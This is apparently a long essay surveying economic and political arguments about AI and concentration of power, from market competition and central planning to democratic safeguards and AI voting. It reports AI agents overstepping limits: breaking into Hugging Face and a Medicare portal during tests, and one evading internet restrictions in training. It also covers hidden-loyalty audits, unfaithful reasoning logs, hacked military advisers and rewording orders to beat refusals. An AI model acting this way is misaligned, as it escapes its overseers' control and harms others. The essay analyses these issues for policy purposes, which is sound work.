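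The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored about 12 points below the best closed one. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September, according to SiliconANGLE, with two other Chinese models at 45 and 44. The gap is small enough to limit what a closed company can charge for routine work, since a dissatisfied customer could switch to a free model. An open model would be less help to a customer who needed the strongest system, for example to defend itself against a cyber attack.

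There is no monopoly yet, but only a few companies make the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers of chips. Goldfarb thinks that continued competition between several models would limit AI developers' power, and that rules allowing open models would limit it further. He expects AI to spread as quickly as personal computers and mobile phones did, and criticizes Brynjolfsson and Hitzig for giving no specific reason why it wouldn't. One possible reason is that a company with a very powerful model might earn more by using it than by selling access to it.

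### Does competition reward caution?

Competition gives companies a reason to please customers, but it can also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide faster. AI developers face the same problem when they consider delaying a model to make it safer.

A hypothetical company could pause training for a month, which would cost it $2 billion in sales and reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $50 billion and everybody else $950 billion. On average, the pause would save the company $0.5 billion, so it wouldn't be worth $2 billion to the shareholders, but it would save society as a whole $10 billion.

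Liability could change the company's decision. If courts made it pay for damage up to the $400 billion it could afford, the pause would save it $4 billion on average. A joint pause could also change the decision. If every rival stopped too, customers couldn't switch to a competitor, and the pause might cost the company only $0.3 billion.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a race as close as the one in September, hardly any company has such a lead. The close competition that protects customers from a monopoly would therefore also release Anthropic from its promise to pause.

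Companies did pause later that year, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

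OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

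These pauses show that firms can be cautious despite competition. OpenAI gave up a release during a close race, though it may have had commercial reasons, since few businesses want an AI agent that might break into another company's computers. But the pauses were voluntary, they mostly came after the harm, and rivals didn't wait. Google announced its new model within days of OpenAI's decision. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

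By the end of the year, there was little sign that the pauses had changed the overall direction. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved over the previous year at nearly twice their earlier rate, though a pause of a few weeks would barely affect that figure. Legal pressure was also slow to arrive in Australia, where OpenAI's agent had broken into the Medicare portal. The country doesn't plan to introduce its law on reporting such incidents until 2027, and in December 2026 companies there were still largely deciding for themselves how cautious to be.

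### Could a planner know enough?

If markets stopped serving most people, a government might be tempted to let AI decide what to produce. Economists debated a similar idea for much of the twentieth century. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state couldn't plan efficiently. If the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells factories, so they have no market price. Without such prices, a planner can't tell whether a tonne of steel would be more useful in a bridge or in a thousand ovens.

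Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that planners could set the prices themselves. In Lange's version, a planning board would announce a price for steel and tell factory managers to treat it as given. The board would raise the price if managers wanted more steel than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up. The board could find the right prices by trial and error, much as a market does.

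Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought this missed the real difficulty. If one person knew everybody's preferences and every available resource, working out the best plan would be a matter of logic. But no one knows all this, because much of it is what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A driver knows that her truck will come back half empty on Thursday, and a shopkeeper knows that one regular customer will accept no substitute for peppermint ice cream. Prices let other people act on such knowledge without having it. If a mine floods and tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and a canning factory on another continent uses less tin without hearing about the flood.

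Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people have it but can't put it into words. A baker can feel when dough is ready, but she may not be able to write instructions that a planner could use.

Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the terms of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig develop the idea with a model of a company, such as a chain of cafés, in which headquarters and several local managers have to decide who should own the shops. Managers who own their shops work harder to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because they can keep earning from that knowledge even if they fall out with headquarters. But a headquarters that owns all the shops can coordinate them better.

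The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates all the shops. The second, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. With two managers, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is certain to produce more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If managers could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), this condition is met when coordination makes their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

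That condition applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge and process it. If the knowledge can't leave the managers' heads, local ownership always does better in the model, as Hayek would have predicted. If headquarters can obtain the knowledge but can handle only K of its N shops, central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that could handle 20 of them would need λ above about 6. If AI let it handle all 100, that threshold would fall to about 1.2.

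Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is easing both limits by turning local knowledge into data and processing far more of it than a person could. One of their early examples is the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. In another, Walmart's headquarters later used sales data from every store to decide what each one should stock. Systems like these take away some of the advantage the shopkeeper had from knowing about the peppermint ice cream.

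Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI can do badly in rare situations that its training data hardly covers, and that people may still be better at reading a customer's face. Even if machines made every decision, distance would sometimes favour local control. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so a vehicle there has to make some decisions alone. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

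Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move the other way. In a café chain, headquarters may have the tacit knowledge, about marketing and suppliers, while the managers follow a manual. If AI gave that knowledge to the managers, they might not need headquarters. He also doubts that a model of one company supports conclusions about socialism. Walmart plans its own operations, but it buys from outside suppliers at market prices and can lose customers to other shops. It can tell from those prices and losses when its plans are wrong. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have neither, which was Mises's original objection.

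### Could even a superintelligent planner do better?

Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could be much better than people at combining information. They doubt that it could get all the information without a market, because people often don't know what they want until they see it at a price. Someone might say in a survey that she would pay more for a quieter dishwasher, and then buy the cheap one. A stronger version of this view, which Hayek also held, is that there was no fact about how much she valued quiet until she had to choose. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* similarly argues that Lange and his successors treated Hayek's problem as one of slow information, which a faster computer would solve. Zou's *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but argues that Hayek's main point survives.

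Better AI might still narrow the gap. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that infers preferences its user has never mentioned, because she keeps choosing houses with large windows near parks. An AI planner could collect such observations from everyone. It could also offer a new dishwasher at a different price in each of three towns and see who bought it. But the more it relied on people's choices at different prices, the more its plan would resemble a market. People would also have a reason to mislead the planner, for example by pretending to need a larger flat.

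Goldstein and Salib's other argument would apply even to a planner that knew everything. It uses the two welfare theorems, which are about Pareto efficient outcomes, in which nobody can become better off without making somebody else worse off. Under the first theorem, a competitive market always reaches a Pareto efficient outcome if certain conditions are met. Under the second, a market can reach any Pareto efficient outcome if people start with the right distribution of wealth.

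The proof of the first theorem is short when the stock of goods is fixed. Suppose a planner could redistribute the goods so that Ann was better off and nobody was worse off. Ann's new basket must cost more than she could afford at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their old one, or they could have bought it and had money left to buy more. The new baskets must therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so the total cost must be the same, and the planner's improvement is impossible.

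Goldstein and Salib conclude that a superintelligent planner couldn't make anyone better off than a well-functioning market would without making someone else worse off. If the market's result were unfair, the government could redistribute money and let people trade again. They concede that a planner might reach the fairer result more cheaply. But they expect markets to become very cheap to run as well, and think it would be unwise to base policy on the assumption of a perfect AI.

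A market in which one family owns everything and everyone else starves can still be Pareto efficient, because feeding anyone would leave the family with less. The second theorem allows for a fairer distribution, but only through transfers that don't change how people behave, and most real taxes do. The first theorem fails if a company can set its own prices, or if a sale harms somebody who isn't part of it. Both could happen in an economy with one dominant AI company. The theorems show that a perfect planner couldn't beat a perfect market, but not that the planner would do worse, or which of the two would come closer to perfection in practice.

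The theorems also take existing products and methods as given. Goldstein and Salib's comparison assumes that there is nothing left to invent, and they aren't sure that will ever be true. As long as there is more to invent, a market lets many companies try different ideas. A single planner would choose which ideas to try, and an inventor it turned down couldn't take the idea to a rival.

That is also the main problem with a planner as a check on power. If Walmart refuses to stock a critic's book, the critic can sell it somewhere else. A planner could deny the critic paper, a job and a flat. Customers, rivals and investors would lose their independent power over production, so any check on the planner's power would depend on who controlled it and whether anyone could replace them.

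### When making a deal costs almost nothing

AI could also improve markets by lowering transaction costs, which are the time and money spent finding a seller, agreeing on terms, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. In 1937 Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why companies exist. Telling an employee what to do is often cheaper than negotiating with a contractor for every task. If AI made negotiating much cheaper, some companies might shrink and buy more from outsiders. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, however, predict larger companies because AI also makes managing cheaper. Whether a company grows or shrinks will depend on which cost falls further.

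Coase later argued that if deals cost nothing, people would bargain to an efficient result whatever rights the law gave them at the start. Suppose smoke from a factory does $100 of damage a day to a laundry, and a filter would cost $60 a day. The filter gets installed whichever of them holds the right. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory installs it. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $80 a day to install the filter, which leaves each of them $20 a day better off.

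Smoke often harms thousands of people slightly, and none of them will spend a week negotiating over a few cents. AI agents might do it for them. Goldstein and Salib use the term "Coasean singularity" for the extreme case in which deals take almost no time or money to make and people bargain away any inefficient arrangement. Pollution and similar harms would then be much easier to deal with. Even then, each neighbour's agent might refuse to contribute to a smoke filter so that the others would pay for it.

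Shahidi and colleagues, who leave superintelligence out of their analysis, give nearer-term examples. Employers and job seekers could describe what they want in ordinary language, and AI could turn the descriptions into full rankings for a matching system that is too demanding for most job markets. If every applicant's agent asked the same questions, an applicant's agent could ask about maternity leave without revealing that she was interested.

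They also warn that making deals easier can make a market worse. If applying for a job takes no effort, an employer may receive thousands of polished applications and struggle to tell who really wants the job. Websites may have to charge AI agents for visiting, and social media companies may have to charge for posts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls the outcome of such an economy "a design choice" because people can still decide what kinds of agents to build and what rules those agents follow.

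Cheap bargaining wouldn't make the results fair. The laundry paid nothing for the filter when it had a right to clean air, but $80 a day when it didn't. Goldstein and Salib accept that if deals cost nothing, the main question left is who starts with what. An unemployed tenant with the best negotiating agent would still have little to offer her landlord.

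## Can existing democratic institutions be strengthened enough?

Democracies have rebuilt their institutions before, and some writers think they can do so again for AI. They propose giving parliaments and courts AI as capable as the government's, requiring several people to approve the most dangerous orders, and building AI systems that refuse to break the law. These reforms would make it harder for one person to seize power. But most of them depend on trustworthy AI, and an AI army loyal to democracy would have to decide for itself who was lawfully in charge.

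### Why keep democracy?

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to push wages down until it ended in crisis. Instead, democracies built welfare states and wages rose. Goldstein and Salib expect liberal institutions to adapt to AI in ways just as hard to foresee, though they accept that the changes may have to be radical. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people replaced by AI could not strike as industrial workers could while they campaigned for the vote.

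One of Goldstein and Salib's main arguments is that democracy corrects mistakes. A commuter who couldn't design a railway timetable can still tell that her train is always late, and vote against the government. Losing parties accept defeat because they can win next time, so a country can get rid of a bad government without bloodshed. They think this will matter more with advanced AI, because governments will face a wider range of possible futures and be less sure which policies are right. A dictator who lived for centuries could also keep a bad policy going far longer than one who died at 80.

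Democracy also helps people with different values live together. A legislature can agree to fund both religious and secular schools, and individual rights protect groups too small to win a vote. Goldstein and Salib expect compromise to become more important too, because people with enhanced minds and AI systems with their own goals may disagree more than people do now and have more destructive ways to fight.

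Advanced AI would weaken the argument that voting pools knowledge, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 study of majority votes. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter has a 55% chance of choosing it, independently of the others. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. If AI made each voter 99% accurate, one voter would be almost as reliable as the majority. And if all 1,001 followed the advice of the same AI, they would make the same mistakes, so their votes would carry no more information than one vote.

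Goldstein and Salib expect one of their two remaining arguments, about public goods, to still hold with AI, but they are unsure about the other, which treats the vote as a promise elites can't easily break.

Goldstein and Salib use invented numbers to argue that democracy is a much better bet than rule by a small, well-meaning group. Suppose the group has a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible future and otherwise achieves nothing, while democracy is certain to achieve 45% of that future. On average, the group would achieve only 10%. It would do better than democracy if its chance of success were above 90%, but nobody has found a way of choosing rulers that is nearly that reliable.

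### AI for parliaments and courts

The executive branch employs far more people than the legislature, so it would gain most from automation. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) proposes a US law to offset this advantage. The law would give Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive, let every member use AI as strong as the executive's best, and give the courts strong AI too.

Inspectors general in American agencies report wrongdoing to Congress under a 1978 law. But Congress can't hire and manage thousands of inspectors, so it left that job to the executive, the branch they are supposed to inspect. Fisher thinks AI inspectors would solve this problem because they need little management. After both branches tested them for bias, the AI inspectors could read every instruction officials gave the executive's AI, every answer, and the reasoning in between. If they found a serious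 violation, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive's computing. Fisher warns that a month's delay might allow as much damage as years of misrule at human speed.

Congress might not be able to stop the executive's AI systems by cutting off their funding. The Treasury, which makes most federal payments, is part of the executive, and the executive might own its data centres outright. Congress would need a shutdown switch controlled by its own staff. But if the switch worked within minutes, a foreign enemy could try to trick Congress into shutting down the country's defences.

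Congress might also leave the inspectors idle if the president's party held a majority. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving information about powerful AI to legislators from all major parties, so that the opposition could raise the alarm. But the records would contain citizens' tax and medical details, so the inspectors would have to report violations without giving politicians the rest of their contents. Even a complete log could mislead because, as Bullock and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning may not match its actual reasoning.

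The inspectors themselves could have a hidden loyalty. Fisher therefore wants people to audit how companies build AI, including the training data. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams that could see the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. If an audit law let inspectors test only the finished product, they could miss a hidden loyalty.

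Companies will object that auditors could leak their secrets. Fisher proposes using AI auditors that forget everything they have seen if they find nothing wrong. People would have to check the first auditors, which would check the next generation, and so on, in what Fisher calls a "trust relay". He thinks the relay has to start while people still do much of the work of building AI, because they can notice tampering and report it.

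A relay can fail at any step. If each generation has a 2% chance of approving a corrupted successor, the chance of at least one failure over 20 generations is about 33%. Fisher proposes several relays, run by different companies, that check one another. If three relays failed independently, the chance that all three had failed would be about 4%. That chance would be higher if the companies shared data and methods. If only one relay reported a problem, people would have to work out whether it was the corrupted one or the only honest one.

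### Making a coup harder

Davidson and colleagues propose writing rules against coups into government contracts and model specs, which are documents that describe how an AI system should behave and that developers train it to follow. The AI would refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. They also want a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests, so a minister couldn't use her department's systems to plan her party's campaign.

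Requests that look innocent separately may be suspicious together, as when one official asks for a general's schedule and another for a floor plan of the national broadcaster. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to keep logs and review them for patterns over many sessions. They also want safeguards against the developers' own executives. Different teams would handle different stages of training, and at least two people would review all the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone could check whether the model had changed.

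They also recommend buying military AI from several suppliers. In one of their scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Advisers from two other companies might have contradicted it. Several suppliers would help less if they had all used the same AI model to build their products, since one hidden loyalty could spread to all those products.

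Davidson and colleagues think no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. They suggest requiring several senior officials to approve orders, and perhaps giving judges a veto. For example, suppose each official has a 95% chance of being reachable within minutes and a 10% chance of going along with a coup, independently of the others.

| Approval required | Chance of approving a lawful order in time | Chance that enough officials would join a coup |
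|---|---|---|
| One official | 95% | 10% |
| All three of three | 86% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring approval from any three of five officials would be faster and safer than relying on one. But if a president had chosen all five for their loyalty, they might all join him or all refuse, and the chance of a coup would be back at 10%. The officials should therefore owe their jobs to different people. The rule would also have to cover only major orders, such as sending forces into the capital, because a unit under fire can't wait for three approvals.

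Davidson and colleagues think these safeguards would help even though a determined leader could remove many of them, partly because removing them would alert other powerful people. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards first. Since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have a reason to support rules against it now.

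Leaders could also abuse those rules. A reader commenting on a summary by Davidson and colleagues suggested that, in a cynical world, leaders would "prevent coups" by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Giving the opposition a say in who supervises the companies would make this harder.

### Powers that governments rarely use in full

Some limits on governments exist only because enforcement is expensive. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. Following one suspect around the clock might take a dozen officers, so the police follow very few people. Software that analyzed the footage from every camera in a city could follow everyone, perhaps without any change in the law. A president could also have AI search his opponents' tax returns for mistakes and leave his supporters' returns alone, and every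 resulting fine might be lawful.

Software already affects whom governments check. Bullock and colleagues report that the American tax authority audits many low earners who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its software to handle. Black single mothers bear much of the burden of these audits. More capable AI could also check the complicated returns of the rich, so it could make enforcement fairer as well as more dangerous.

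If AI makes enforcement cheap, legislatures will have to write into law the limits that its cost used to impose. For example, they could require a warrant to track anyone for more than a day, or make tax officials pick returns for audit at random. Bullock and colleagues also recommend privacy-enhancing technologies. Cryptography can let someone prove she is entitled to a benefit without revealing her name. This protects her even from officials who ignore the law, because they never obtain the information. But Bullock and colleagues also worry about weak states, and a government that couldn't investigate anyone would struggle to stop criminals who used AI.

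### AI that refuses illegal orders

A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders, whoever gave them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require this of AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government. The agents would serve their users loyally, but only within a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

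They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman" and compare it with the "bad man" that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1897, who obeys the law only to avoid punishment. Unlike a human official, an AI henchman has no fear of prison, so it would break the law whenever it calculated that its boss would get away with it. It might even hide the crime from him so that he could honestly deny knowing about it. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI to behave instead like someone who treats the law itself as a reason to act, though they don't claim that it would have to feel any sense of duty.

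This would also matter in cases far less serious than a coup, such as the treatment of prisoners. The US Constitution forbids prison officials from deliberately ignoring a prisoner's serious medical needs. Suppose a prisoner will lose his sight unless he gets a pill every day for a month, and a guard who dislikes him orders the AI system that runs the pharmacy to withhold it. A henchman would obey if nobody was likely to find out, while a law-following system would dispense the pill. A lawsuit might come too late to save his sight, and legal immunities often protect officials from paying damages.

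Lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate laws into code, which is hopeless for a phrase such as "reasonable force". O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI can now read statutes and judgments directly, and that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. They also propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them full legal persons, which would answer Veitch's objection that it makes no sense to call an AI agent's actions illegal. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal models for such duties and examines whether law-following AI is technically feasible. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions of the idea among more than 40 scholars in August 2025, but does not present their views as a consensus.

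Reliability is a serious obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI agents to follow the law by default, and the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026 did so without OpenAI intending it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say governments should verify that agents will obey the law even when told to break it, before giving them any power. The standard would have to be very high, because if a system refused 99.9% of illegal orders, a general who reworded an order 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting it obeyed, assuming each attempt was independent. Davidson and colleagues warn that one wrong answer from a military system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

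Requiring AI to follow the law is also an incomplete safeguard. A ruler who controls the legislature can change the law and then have law-following AI enforce it. Even without such a ruler, laws can be unjust. In 1955 a bus driver in Montgomery, Alabama, had Rosa Parks arrested for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger, as the city's segregation rules required. Another driver might have let her stay seated, but an AI system that strictly followed those rules would not have. Law-following AI would prevent officials from quietly disregarding any law, whether good or bad.

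### Machines loyal to democracy

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that sharing control of the army among several officials would be enough. If the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs all had to approve every order, they could agree to rule together. He considers requiring 51% of voters to approve each order with digital keys, but thinks it unlikely that anyone would set this up. In October 2026 he proposed making military AI loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He argues that democracy already depends on soldiers who believe in it, so the AI that replaces them should believe in it too.

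He calls this "Kemalist AI", after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. The Turkish army came to see itself as the republic's guardian and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, each time claiming to protect the republic. These coups show that soldiers who are loyal to a principle can still turn against an elected government.

Making AI soldiers loyal to democracy also leaves hard cases unresolved. Britain was due to hold a general election in 1940, but Parliament repeatedly postponed it until 1945 because of the war. Hardly anyone now regards this as a coup, but people would judge a president differently if he postponed an election for five years because of a war he had started. AI soldiers would need a way to distinguish these cases, and their designers would have to choose it years in advance.

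A court could decide such cases, and Fisher proposes that AI follow the constitution as judges interpret it. This works when the courts have already ruled. At Little Rock in 1957, the Arkansas National Guard kept the nine students out on the governor's orders, and guards who followed the federal courts would have let them in. However, South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on President Yoon's martial law, but his troops needed an answer the same night.

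Designers could avoid some of this with a few clear prohibitions, such as never stopping a legislature from meeting. Machines that followed this rule would have refused to close the National Assembly, and they would not have needed to judge whether martial law was justified. But a rule that kept armed forces away from the building altogether would also stop them from protecting legislators against a mob like the one that broke into the US Capitol in January 2021. A better rule might let troops enter only if the legislature's own leaders asked for them.

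Somebody must also be able to correct the machines' values, because the first version will contain mistakes that would otherwise be permanent. But if a small group could make the corrections, it could turn the army to its own purposes. The best compromise may be to require a procedure as demanding as amending the constitution, which in the United States takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that aligning AI with laws is more legitimate than aligning it with values. One advantage is that legislatures debate and amend laws in public. Engineers would still have to retrain the machines, though, so auditors would need to check that the engineers had made only the change the legislature approved.

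Alexander admits that his proposal is already a form of handover, because the government would ultimately rest on AI that believed in democracy. He thinks this differs little from relying on human soldiers, except that it is "more final". Davidson described a similar idea on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. To maintain a balance of power, he would hand work over to AI systems that follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people.

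How much power people hand over depends on what the machines are allowed to do. A system that only reports wrongdoing leaves people to act on it. A system that can refuse orders has a veto, which might have been enough in Seoul. A system that could arrest a president on its own would have much more power, and the Turkish coups are a reason not to give it that power. Yet even machines that could only refuse orders would sometimes choose the winner. If two candidates both claimed to have won an election, the machines would have to obey one of them or neither.

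I think Alexander underestimates one difference between AI and human soldiers. A human army contains hundreds of thousands of people who disagree about politics and have families among the public, so a mistaken order may divide them. Copies of a single AI system would probably all interpret the constitution the same way, so the entire army could make the same mistake. Using several systems would restore some variety, but the army could split in two if they disagreed about who was president.

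### What if AI systems could vote?

Alexander's AI soldiers would protect democracy without taking part in it. Goldstein and Salib argue that if AI systems have goals of their own, they should have legal rights and duties, because an AI that could own property and make contracts would have something to lose by breaking the law. Courts would first need a way to tell one AI from another. If one of 1,000 identical copies committed fraud, a court would have to decide which of them should pay. Property rights would also bring some of the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, since AI systems with their own money could outbid people for land and energy.

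Giving AIs voting rights would be riskier because AI is easy to copy. If an AI voter cost $20 to create, $3 billion would create 150 million of them, roughly the number of Americans who vote in a presidential election. $40 million would be enough in a race that came down to two million votes. Parents can't gain votes this way because children are expensive and often disagree with them about politics, but a company could train its AI voters to agree with it, so leaders would need to please whoever could buy the most computers.

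Goldstein and Salib list several ways to prevent this. Each has a drawback if AI systems have interests that matter morally, which Goldstein and Salib leave open.

| Remedy | How it would work | Cost if AI systems have interests of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | AI that does a particular person's bidding gets no vote, since it would only duplicate that person's | Officials might wrongly exclude an independent AI, which would then have no say over laws on deleting it |
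| A capped share | All AI votes together count for a fixed fraction of the total | Each AI's vote counts for less as more of them exist |
| Limits on copying | The law restricts how many AI systems anyone can create | The state controls whether they can reproduce |
| Built-in values | New AI voters receive partly random political views, or basic liberal values | Other people decide what they believe |
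| Entrenchment | The constitution protects these rules from ordinary majorities | An unfair rule is hard to change |

Excluding an AI that only wants what its owner wants is easy to defend. Such an AI is difficult to identify, though, because a company could train a million systems to claim they have independent opinions.

A cap would stop AI voters from outvoting people, but it wouldn't make them harmless. Suppose their votes counted for 10% of the total. If they all backed one candidate, she could win with about 45% of human votes, so the company that created most of them might choose the president in a close election. The cap could also make votes very unequal. With 150 million human voters and a billion AI voters, the same 10% cap would make each AI's vote count for a sixtieth of a human's.

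Limits on copying AI systems would address the cause of the problem, but inspectors would have to monitor every large data centre. Countries without such limits could also create more AI workers and gain an economic advantage. A country with limits could reduce its disadvantage by limiting only how many AI systems can vote, but it would then have a large population of AI workers without political rights.

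Goldstein and Salib think every party should prefer rules against buying votes in this way, because a race to create voters would be expensive and uncertain, and the winner might destroy the democracy that everyone benefits from. The parties could agree most easily before any of them had a large lead in AI. Goldstein and Salib would put many of the rules in the constitution, because AI voters and their owners could otherwise use their first majority to repeal them. But that would weaken democracy's ability to correct its mistakes, which is one of Goldstein and Salib's main reasons for keeping democracy. If people later concluded that AI systems could suffer and deserved a greater say, a minority could block an amendment for decades.

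## Would power stay balanced if everyone had their own AI and a share of its income?

Some people argue that AI would be less likely to concentrate power if everyone could use powerful AI or owned a share of what it earns. These proposals would solve different problems. A tenant could use an AI lawyer to fight an eviction, and a dividend to pay her rent. Wide access would make a monopoly less likely, but it would also help dangerous people and still leave whoever had the most computers far ahead. Shared ownership would give people an income, but little power if the government could stop the payments.

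### The case for many competing AIs

Naam wants "plural AI", many competing models that almost everyone can use. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (November 2026), he compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. Pope Alexander VI warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Martin Luther later used them to spread his attack on the Church across Germany. Naam thinks that people in power have often called a technology too dangerous for the public when it mainly threatened their own position.

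Naam's practical argument is that wide access to competing models would help defenders. If hospitals and water companies used rival models, a flaw in one model would expose fewer of them, and people could use one company's AI to check another's. Wide access would also let a hospital find and fix weaknesses in its own software. Naam thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run, though he expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adapt quickly. He adds that many attackers already trick closed commercial models into helping them, so keeping models closed doesn't stop criminals from using them.

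Naam also expects competition between AI companies to last because customers can switch models very easily. An office that stops using Windows has to replace programs and retrain staff, but one that changes chatbots can keep asking the same questions. Switching may become harder if an assistant has ten years of information about someone's work, health and family.

Naam rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, but their history partly supports him. The economist Kaushik Basu points out in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. Countries showed restraint after the Soviet Union and a few others had built their own. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and each could probably tell who had attacked it. Billions of people with powerful AI would be much harder to deter, especially if they could attack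 anonymously.

In another essay, Naam contrasts the plural world with a "singleton", a single extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who are also the first to build one. He puts the burden of proof on the singleton's supporters. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the last century's worst catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who asks for a monopoly. It is weaker evidence about the chance of extinction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it.

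Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That condition is demanding, since it seems to exclude a model that a small group could use to kill millions of people. Evidence of the risk might also come too late. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

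### Dickens's gradual plan

Dickens (2026) expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default, but *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* sketches how wide access might prevent this. Dickens uses "democratizing AI" to mean that many people have it, as distinct from one superintelligence that a democratic government controls or that citizens direct by voting. A majority could use a shared superintelligence to make everyone live as the majority wished, which the writer Andy Masley calls "homogenizing democracy". For example, it might vote to close a small religion's schools. Members of that religion would have some means of protecting themselves if they had powerful AI of their own.

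Dickens doubts that anyone could simply build a superintelligence and hand it out, because the builder might decide to keep it. He suggests moving in small steps instead, starting by giving everyone an assistant that is smart but not superintelligent. Developers would then make a slightly better version, which couldn't defeat all the existing assistants combined, and give it to everyone before improving it again. A developer that kept the new version to itself would risk a conflict it couldn't win against the rest of the world.

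The steps must be smaller when one developer has a larger share of the world's computing power. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI's strength is its model's quality multiplied by its computing power. A developer with 10% of the world's computing power would need a model nine times as good as everyone else's to match them all combined. A developer with 40% would need one only 1.5 times as good, so even a modest improvement could be dangerous.

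The plan also relies on everyone else to notice when a developer gets ahead and to act together. A developer could keep its new version secret and use it to build a better one. Even if the secret came out, the owners of the older assistants would have to agree to fight, and each might wait for the others, as officers do when they hear of a coup.

Dickens calls the plan less bad than many others. He gives it perhaps a 1–10% chance of overcoming a developer's refusal to share, and doubts it would do anything about misuse. He would prefer an international treaty to pause AI development, and he doesn't think his plan would be easier to carry out than a treaty. Under his plan, governments would still need a binding agreement to keep progress slow, a way to monitor the chips, and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated.

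### What wide access would leave unsolved

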